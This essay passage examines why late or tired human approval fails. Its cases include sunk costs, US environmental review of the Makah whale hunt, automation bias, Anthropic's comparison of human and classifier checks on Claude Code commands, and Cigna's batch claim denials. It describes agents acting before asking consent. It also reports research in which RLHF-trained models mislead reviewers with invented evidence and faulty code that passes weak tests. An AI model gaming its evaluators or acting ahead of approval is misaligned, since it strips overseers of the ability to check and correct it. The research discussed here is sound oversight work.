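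## When refusal has become too costly

Suppose both objections reach the official on Friday and convince her that the city should never have chosen the wall. She may still be right to sign if the city has already paid for most of the work. Refusing won't bring that money back, so she has to compare the cost of finishing the wall with what the finished wall would be worth.

Consider a project that costs 100 and returns 70. An approver who sees it before work starts should refuse, which saves the city 30. But suppose she first sees it after the preparer has spent 60. Finishing costs another 40 and returns 70, so approving the project leaves the city 30 better off than stopping it. Overall, the project loses 30 if she approves it and 60 if she refuses.

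Once the preparer has spent more than 30, the difference between the full cost and the return, finishing the project loses less than stopping it. A preparer who can spend 31 without asking can therefore get this project past an approver who is rational, well informed and free to refuse. Requiring her approval at the start would have saved the city 30, but requiring it later saves nothing because the project goes ahead either way. Refusal would make sense at that stage only if the city could recover enough money by stopping. If it could resell the materials for 35 after spending 60, she should refuse, because finishing would gain only 30.

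### Throwing good money after bad

An approver makes the sunk-cost error if she continues a project because of what it has already cost. If finishing would cost 80 and return 70, she should stop, whether the city has already spent 60 or 600. Psychologists use "escalation of commitment" to mean the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, especially one that people chose themselves.

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment, in which 240 business students played the role of a company executive. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, learned how both had performed over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two lines. Others took over after someone else had made the first choice. Students gave a failing product line far more money if they had chosen it themselves.

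Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising product line. The replication was not exact, since Staw had also asked the students to justify their first choice in writing. FORRT's catalogue entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one other replication, with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

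There is better evidence that some people hold on to a bad choice when they have worked for it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants earned a lottery by completing a task and could then swap it for one that was plainly better, but 23 percent kept the worse lottery. People tend to overvalue whatever they own, but this explained only about a third of the effect. The error is real, but an organisation shouldn't assume that every approver will make it. A single remedy is also unlikely, because researchers have proposed many different causes, which *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compares in a meta-analysis.

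Continuing after a loss is sometimes the right decision. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, noted that people can often recover a loss by committing more, as with the project that costs 40 to finish and returns 70. An outsider who sees only that the city kept paying for a bad project can't tell whether the approver made a mistake or responded sensibly to someone else's.

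Organisations can reduce escalation by giving the later decision to a new person. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that banks escalated less in their commercial lending when they changed the decision-maker or monitored more closely. But some lenders avoided this scrutiny by not downgrading a borrower's risk rating, and then committed more to that borrower. Dunegan tested separating the first and later decisions in another working organisation and found conditional support for it. A new decision-maker may avoid the sunk-cost error, but can't help when finishing a project costs 40 and returns 70, because even someone with no attachment to the project should approve it.

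### Other ways to close an option

Money is only one reason why refusal becomes difficult. If the deadline for the national grant is Friday at midnight and the application names the wall, refusing the wall loses the grant, even if the basin would also have qualified. If the mayor has already announced the wall on television, refusing it means a public reversal. A signed contract may carry a cancellation fee. The engineers who understood the basin may have moved to other jobs, so reviving it would take a year. A crew may have demolished part of the old wall to make room, which makes refusal harder because the default outcome is now worse. City accounts would show the cancellation fee, but probably not the lost expertise or the mayor's embarrassment.

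Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, uses the software engineering term "binding time" for the point in a system's life at which a decision's outcome becomes fixed. An approval is late if the decision binds before the approver sees it. Tan also says that one decision dominates another if it determines the other's options, information or standard of success. In the city's case, the decision to demolish the old wall dominates the decision to build a new one, though it may look like minor site preparation.

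AI agents can reach the binding time in seconds. Suppose an agent emails the tender to forty construction firms and then asks the official to approve sending it. She can send a correction, but the firms have already seen the city's plans and budget. The screen shows a request for consent, but it only notifies her of what the agent has already done. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is neither a gate nor a switch for sending the email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a scale of agent authority that runs from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions under approval, to changing things directly. An agent that acts before asking has the most authority on this scale, even if its operators describe it as needing approval.

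### The whale hunt

US environmental law has treated the timing and quality of a review as separate requirements. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. According to *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA* (Snowden, 2011), courts must be able to check this study before an agency makes major decisions or invests enough to compromise the review.

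In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied this principle to whaling. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, had hunted whales for some 1,500 years but stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the species recovered, the tribe asked the US government to help it obtain an international quota of up to five whales a year. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt. NOAA didn't promise an environmental assessment until July 1997, after opponents complained. It finished the assessment on 17 October 1997, four days after signing a second agreement and one day before the international whaling meeting. The assessment found no significant environmental effect.

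Two of the three judges held that the assessment came too late. Earlier rulings required agencies to assess environmental effects before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the majority found that NOAA had made such a commitment in March 1996. An unfavourable assessment after that date might have forced NOAA to break its contract. The majority also thought the prior promise had very probably slanted the assessment, and pointed out that NOAA could have made the promise conditional on the environmental findings.

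They compared the case with an earlier one in which the US Forest Service wanted to build a logging road before studying the timber sales. Once the road was built, its cost would no longer count against the sales, so the sales could look worthwhile even if the road and the logging together were not. This would match the project described above if the road cost 60 and the logging cost 40 and returned 70.

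The dissenting judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, argued that nothing irreversible had happened, because the international commission still had to grant a quota and the agency still had to issue regulations before the hunt could begin. He thought it wasteful to prepare 200 pages of analysis before knowing whether the hunt was possible. He also objected that the majority had found no fault in the assessment. Agencies study projects because they already want to carry them out, he wrote, and if judges penalize agencies for putting that preference in writing, officials will stop writing it down.

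Kleinfeld's point about irreversibility has some merit, because a promise to support a proposal is easier to abandon than a half-built road. But the majority was also concerned about the people writing the assessment, who knew which answer would cause their agency trouble. A commitment can therefore make an approver's evidence less reliable even when she remains free to refuse. The majority limited its holding to the unusual facts of the case and said agencies may still identify a preferred option before the study is complete. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations the judges had relied on, and the Supreme Court told courts to defer more to agencies in such cases, so a similar challenge might now be harder to win.

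### While all options are open

Article 6(4) of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights with parties mainly in Europe and Central Asia, requires "early public participation, when all options are open". The rule protects members of the public who want to influence a permit, but what an approver can do also depends on whether options are still open. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the findings of the committee that reviews complaints under the treaty.

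In a French case, the committee found that nothing, formal or informal, may prevent the permitting authority from refusing an application outright. A legal power to refuse is not enough if authorities never or hardly ever refuse in comparable circumstances. This test needs some care, because a low refusal rate can also have innocent causes, as with the surveillance court. It is more convincing when applications arrive after construction, because the reason nobody refuses is then obvious. In a Slovak case about a nuclear power plant, the committee said that once a plant exists, political and commercial pressure effectively ends any discussion of whether to build it differently.

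Several other findings concern options that closed with little or no construction. In the Netherlands, a 2006 agreement had set 2033 as the closing date for a nuclear plant. When the licence came up for amendment in 2013, the authorities could refuse only on grounds of nuclear safety, so the committee did not accept that all options were open. In a Lithuanian case, governments had settled where a power line would cross the border before the public could comment. The public notice also described an overhead line, which suggested that burying the cable was no longer possible, even though the law still allowed it. The committee added that potential European funding must not rule out a proper look at the alternatives.

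The rule allows some early commitments. A Dutch municipality's decision "in principle" to cooperate with a wind-farm developer was allowed because the province could still leave the site out of its plan. Authorities may also promote a favourite option, as long as people can challenge it and propose others. By this standard, the city could name the wall in a grant application if the funder would let it switch to the basin later.

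### What a court can do once work has begun

Judges can cancel an approval, suspend a contract, stop construction or order a new review. The Metcalf majority had the agencies withdraw their finding of no significant effect, suspend the agreement with the Makah tribe and prepare a new assessment. The judges worried that the new assessment would also be written to fit a decision already made, but left the agencies to work out how to keep it objective. The court could not undo the killing of a whale by Makah hunters in May 1999, a year before the ruling.

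The government approved the hunt again. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit found that the new assessment left substantial questions unanswered and ruled against the government a second time. It also rejected the argument that the case was moot because the quota had expired. The second approval partly supports Kleinfeld's prediction that another study would be unlikely to change the agency's mind. But he also thought such documents were valuable mainly because they give opponents information to use, and these opponents challenged the new assessment in a second case and won.

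Other courts have declined to intervene at a late stage. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, let a construction project proceed even though the agency had filed its environmental statement too late, because nobody disputed what the statement said. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit left 20-year contracts in force in their third year, because Congress had required the agency to put them into effect.

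A new review can't recreate the original decision once the money has been spent. If a court halts the project after the city has spent 60, an honest reviewer will recommend finishing it. The court could order the city to abandon the project anyway. That would leave the city 30 worse off, but it might persuade the next preparer to ask before spending.

### Late overrides in combat

In combat, a decision can come too late because there is no time left to think, even if nobody has spent money or signed anything. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest.

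Santoro's example is a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. A given white van may carry explosives or a family, and an operator has only weak clues, such as its route and timing. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that each engagement is too novel for a model by arguing that a frightened person with seconds to decide is unlikely to handle novelty better.

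Santoro also thinks that commanders and lawmakers, not the operator, should decide beforehand how many missed threats are acceptable to avoid killing a civilian, and that designers should build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is malfunctioning instead of second-guessing each target. He considers this compatible with US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Responsibility would extend to the people who designed, bought and deployed the system, according to how careful each had been.

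The best reply is that holding fire is easier to reverse than firing. Suppose the system marks 100 vans as threats and 10 of them carry only civilians. A hurried operator holds fire on 3 of those 10, but also on 9 of the 90 real threats. If every real threat that escapes kills someone, these refusals may do more harm than good. But even an operator with poor judgment can be useful if soldiers can follow a van and decide again ten minutes later. Most of the 9 mistakes then only cause a delay, while the other 3 decisions save civilian lives.

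Santoro's argument also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does, but a soldier who has just heard on the radio that a family is fleeing in a white van knows more. Santoro offers no data on how often overrides help. He rejects them only as the primary safeguard, so an army could accept most of his argument and still keep an override for cases where waiting is safe.

### Bringing the decision forward

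The most direct remedy is to have the approver judge the plan before anyone carries it out, as users of the coding agent Devin do. People have more time for this than for approving each action. Tan observes that in software, design decisions are rare and have extremely high stakes, while decisions made as the program runs are extremely frequent and trivial on their own. This doesn't show whether reviewers are more willing to reject a plan than a single command.

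Plan approval works only if the preparer can't commit much beforehand. The city could cap spending before approval at a few percent of a project's cost and write every early contract so that it ends without penalty if the official refuses. The Metcalf majority suggested a similar condition for NOAA's promise. A spending cap doesn't cover demolition or public announcements, so the city would have to list those separately as steps that need the official's consent.

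Some actions can begin as reversible trials. An agent can make its changes on a copy of a database, and the official can inspect the result before the real one changes. The city could put up temporary flood barriers for one winter before it pours concrete. Zhu and Cai propose letting agents do more only where there is evidence that people or systems can detect a failure and recover from it safely. But a trial can also create commitments, for example if residents come to depend on the temporary barriers. Some acts, such as sending a confidential file to a journalist, have no reversible version.

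The city can also pay to keep an alternative ready in case the official refuses the wall. Suppose it pays 5 to keep the right to buy the basin land and to keep the basin's design up to date. After the city has spent 60 on the wall, finishing it still gains 30. But if the basin would cost 50 and return 90, switching gains 40, and the official should refuse the wall even then. Without the right to buy the land, she could only have chosen between finishing the wall and building nothing. Tan's definition of an AI-native system includes a similar safeguard, which allows an AI to rewrite the system's code only if a verified fallback remains available.

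### Early ignorance and late knowledge

An approver can refuse more freely early on, but she knows less then. Before anyone has drilled into the eastern stretch, she can't know whether the ground will hold. Agencies have cited this lack of information to postpone environmental reviews, and Snowden argues that courts must not let them do so just because data are hard to obtain or the effects are uncertain.

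Several decision points, or gates, give her some of both. For projects they built themselves, US agencies had to prepare the environmental statement at the "go-no go" stage and supplement it later if necessary. The Aarhus committee also accepts decisions in tiers, and ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, notes that governments have some freedom over which options to discuss at each tier.

Suppose that the wall again costs 100, but that it returns 150 if the ground is sound and 20 if it isn't. There is a 60 percent chance that the ground is sound. The average return is 98, so an approver who must decide everything at the start should refuse. Test drilling accounts for 10 of the cost and correctly identifies either kind of ground 90 percent of the time. Laying the foundations accounts for another 50 and shows for certain whether the ground is sound.

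| When she can stop the project | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Only at the start | 0 (she refuses) |
| Only after the drilling | 19.6 |
| Only after the foundations | 6 |
| After the drilling and again after the foundations | 20.4 |

She knows most after the foundations, but by then the city has spent 60. She learns slightly less from the drilling, but it costs far less, so a gate after the drilling is worth more than three times as much as one after the foundations. Adding the later gate to the earlier one raises the average gain by only 0.8, because bad ground rarely passes the drilling and stopping after the foundations saves little. If the extra gate would cause a delay that costs more than 0.8, the city should leave it out.

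Gates can also hide a bad project. A preparer whose project costs 100 and returns 70 might first ask for 35 for "preparatory works". If the official approves that request without asking what the whole project will cost and return, spending the remaining 65 to get 70 will look like a good investment. The Aarhus committee has found that public participation at later stages can't make up for leaving the public out when the authorities chose the site. The official's first approval therefore has to cover whether the city wants the wall at all, even though she knows least about it at that point.

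## How reviewers behave at the end of the line

Extra approval gates give the official more chances to refuse, but each one also takes up her attention. Even if the brief is complete, the alternatives are still open and the city has spent nothing, she can approve a bad plan because she trusts the recommendation too much or has stopped looking for faults.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion, and to look less hard for errors, because the suggestion came from a machine. It can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid were more likely to miss the event than students who had no aid.

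People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which they spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

An AI system's estimate is usually relevant evidence, so moving towards it can be sensible. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, so an expert who first said 20 percent and then saw 40 would typically settle near 30. They moved further under time pressure. If the expert and the AI were equally accurate and erred independently,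 the midpoint would be the best estimate. But the experts moved towards the AI's figure whether doing so improved their estimate or made it worse, so their own judgement only partly protected them from bad advice.

An approver should sometimes conclude that she can't tell whether a plan is sound. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice are less willing to say so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. For the official, "I don't know" would be a good reason to order a ground survey, so failing to say it could do as much harm as choosing the wrong answer.

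### When faults are rare

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

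Lack of practice is only part of what Bainbridge called the irony of automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch for the machine's rare failures, which people do badly. A more reliable system can leave its operator less prepared for the failures that remain.

Reviewers may also make less effort when preparers are better, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters.

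### The Anthropic experiment

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default settings of Claude Code, its coding agent. Until then, the agent normally asked users for permission before running a command. Under the new default, called auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an experiment that compared this check with human approval.

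A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often each caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

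| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught six, so they seem to have had particular trouble with the commands that the check missed.

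Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Research on vigilance would predict this fall, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

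Anthropic had a product to justify, and the testers probably did worse than careful developers would, because they were working in a test environment with no code or customers of their own to lose. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. In the evaluation described there, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use. It also missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions, compared with 11 percent in the later experiment. Anthropic says in the post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

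Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's evidence strongly suggests that people who click through prompts miss most dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how well a developer would review three prompts a day about her own live database.

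### Why people approve 97 percent of prompts

In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The surveillance court's high approval rate was ambiguous for a similar reason. The planted commands are more informative because the right answer was known.

Reading every prompt may not seem worthwhile. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 15 seconds, a developer who checks every prompt spends more than four hours for each dangerous command she meets. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

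*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how reviewers' individually sensible decisions to rely on AI without checking can settle into a shared standard that is worse for everyone. Suppose ten city departments each spend 1 unit on checking their agents' work, and each department's checks prevent 5 units of harm, spread evenly across all ten. A department that stops checking saves 1 unit and suffers only 0.5 units of additional harm. If all ten stop, each saves 1 unit but suffers 5. Hila argues that communication and institutional rules can prevent this outcome, but the model is theoretical and the paper includes no measurements of real offices.

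### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue her own task while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent takes over more of the work, she gets less practice and may eventually lack the knowledge to judge that work.

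Parts of this argument have good support. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and decades of research on automation have documented lost skills and attention. But Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment. Much of the recent evidence they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, including a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such studies make it plausible that a year of approving an agent's actions would make someone a worse approver, but they don't show it directly. Fatigue within a session also differs from lost skill, because a night's sleep may cure the fatigue.

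Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate its results, while people using an agent authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. This is a forecast, and the comparison with search engines does little to test it.

Suggested measures for keeping human review effective include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and known errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. However, monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to evaluate staff. A reviewer who fears this might reject more proposals just to look attentive.

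### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI system that favoured one race. It analysed decisions by 528 American adults, who had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Each participant first chose without advice and then handled three more vacancies with recommendations from a simulated AI.

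Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white candidates. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90 percent of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, they chose each group at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

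The experiment made it easy to follow the AI, because all four serious candidates were equally good and the recommendation could act as a tie-breaker. It therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a better candidate to follow the AI. The bias was also nearly impossible to recognise from one vacancy. Each participant saw a single list with the most extreme bias, in which both of the AI's recommended candidates came from the same group. A fair system that picked two of the four at random would do the same a third of the time. Detecting the bias would require comparing recommendations across many vacancies, which a manager who approves one shortlist at a time never sees side by side.

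Wilson and colleagues also had some participants, before choosing, take a test of unconscious associations like those used in workplace bias training. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13 percent, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports training as a remedy.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to internal documents and former employees, software flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of acceptable diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any patient files. One former Cigna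 doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for those two months. The company would have had to pay for far more labour to make the reviews real.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal this kind of refusal, so its doctors would rarely find out that they had been wrong.

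Cigna disputes this account. It describes the process, called PxDx, as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments, with no algorithms or AI. By its figures, 94 percent of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically. The company says nobody loses care because the review happens after treatment, and a physician can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the mismatches, but its reply gives no figure for how long they spend.

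Automation bias is a poor explanation for what ProPublica described, because even the most sceptical doctor couldn't have found a mistake in a file she never opened. If matching codes is enough to settle these claims, as Cigna's description suggests, the doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision, and if the claims do need medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too little time for it.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The health plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The ruling did not settle whether the patients' allegations are true. In August 2026 the two sides were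 still questioning witnesses, and the patients had not yet filed their request to proceed as a class action, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If people anchor on a recommendation, an obvious remedy is to have them decide first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step didn't lengthen the task.

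Greater independence can therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. If judging first leads a reviewer to reject 4 more of the wrong ones but also 9 more of the right ones, she makes 5 more mistakes. The change could still be worthwhile if approving a wrong recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a right one, as with a command that deletes a live database.

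The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still moved halfway to the AI's, so recording a judgement first doesn't remove the AI's influence. It does leave a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand, which Mitchell and colleagues consider useful for later audits.

Before she opens the brief, the flood official can't compare twelve measures herself, but she could write down which outcomes matter most to her and what finding would make her refuse. If she wrote "residents who can't leave their homes" and the brief gave no figure for them, she would at least notice the gap. This takes much less effort than a full first judgement, and the experiments with radiologists and pathologists don't show whether it would work.

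### Forcing questions

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them, which made people decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These steps reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing them the advice and an explanation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

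Ghosh and colleagues ran a newer test on a task closer to the official's. They had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing and the draft it produced. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both seemed to add nothing and may have done harm.

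Participants still thought the what-if questions were more helpful. An organisation that chose safeguards by asking reviewers which they preferred might therefore pick the less effective one. The experiment used writing tasks and doesn't show whether people would still think about the questions after answering them every day for a year.

For the flood plan, a good question would be "What does this plan assume about the ground under the eastern stretch?" It would direct the official to a subject her brief leaves out, but she would still need someone to find the answer.

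### Fewer, weightier requests

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which fits the idea that reviewers do better with fewer, more meaningful decisions.

The gap is large, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch. Users may reject a plan just to change a detail, such as a file name, and a plan contains many more details to disagree with than a single command does. Nobody planted faulty plans to see whether users would notice them. Even when a plan is good, the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

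A machine check can reduce the number of requests and raise the share that deserve attention. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier would flag about 40 safe actions and 8 dangerous ones. A person who reviewed only those 48 could spend several minutes on each, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

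About two dangerous actions would never reach the reviewer. To catch them, she would also have to inspect about 9,950 other actions, and she would probably miss both if she did no better than Anthropic's testers. Saving her attention matters more than the chance of catching them, unless a single miss would be a disaster. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

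### What is left for people

When a machine catches 89 percent of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6 percent, asking people to approve every command mostly adds delay and leaves someone to blame for what gets through. But the machine's remaining mistakes suggest where people could help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier post, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history. The user can settle the question in seconds if the agent asks about that specific action, rather than including it among fifty other requests.

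The official also knows things that an automated check may not include. The check could confirm that the wall's costs add up and that the brief mentions every ground survey, but it couldn't decide whether the city should accept more flooding in the next town downstream. She can spend her time on that question if the check has covered the arithmetic.

People also have to decide what the machine should block and check whether it does. Claude Code's users can tell the classifier which systems to trust and add their own rules. An organisation that relies on such a check could have a specialist examine a random sample of the actions it allowed, with enough time for each. The specialist would look for patterns that no single approval would reveal, such as the racial preferences in the hiring experiment. This work is slower than approving prompts, but one person can do it for many users.

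All of these jobs require someone who understands the work well enough to disagree with the machine. If the city's engineers only read what the agents write, they will gradually lose that ability. The city could have them do one small flood study a year without agents and compare their answer with the agents' answer to the same question. That would take several weeks of their time, and a budget committee will be tempted to cut it if the two answers agree for a few years.

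## When AI systems are trained to win approval

A tired or trusting reviewer can miss faults even in work that wasn't shaped to please her. Many AI systems, however, learn from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The second model is then used to train the system, rewarding it for answers that people would probably rate highly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that developers still often use human or AI feedback of this kind in the later stages of training.

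A system can get a high rating by doing good work or by making its work look good. The two mostly go together when reviewers can check an answer, but otherwise a convincing wrong answer gets the same rating as a right one, and training makes both more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the people who rate flood briefs like confident recommendations and can't check soil data, the agents will learn to write confidently about soil even when the data don't support their claims.

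### What training did to reviewers' judgement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge the work of small language models before and after such training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test it. The reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

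For the passages, the researchers tried two sources of reward. One predicted people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. The models' answers became barely more accurate in any of the three set-ups, but the reviewers' judgement changed a great deal:

| | Passages, ratings of similar arguments | Passages, public votes | Programs |
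|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, reviewers in the first column did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because those who tested programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented evidence that readers found more convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the reviewers' own tests.

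Suppose an official reviews 100 flood plans, 60 of them sound, and approves all the sound ones. If she also approves 30 percent of the 40 bad plans, she approves 72 in total, 12 of them bad. If training the AI to win approval raises that share to 48 percent, she approves about 79, of which about 19 are bad. The city sees a higher approval rate, although the plans are no better.

The reviewers in the experiment hadn't supplied any of the ratings used in training. The models had learned to exploit weaknesses that many people share, so a city can't protect itself just by choosing an official who has never rated the system's work.

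The programming result may exaggerate the problem because the training reward was deliberately weak. It required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, which imitated how reviewers had checked programs in a pilot study. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong programs misled reviewers far less often. Developers can therefore avoid much of the effect when they can check answers fully, but nobody can fully check a flood wall whose value depends on a flood that hasn't happened. The experiment also used small models and reviewers who had only minutes, so its figures don't estimate how often a current system would mislead an official who had a week.

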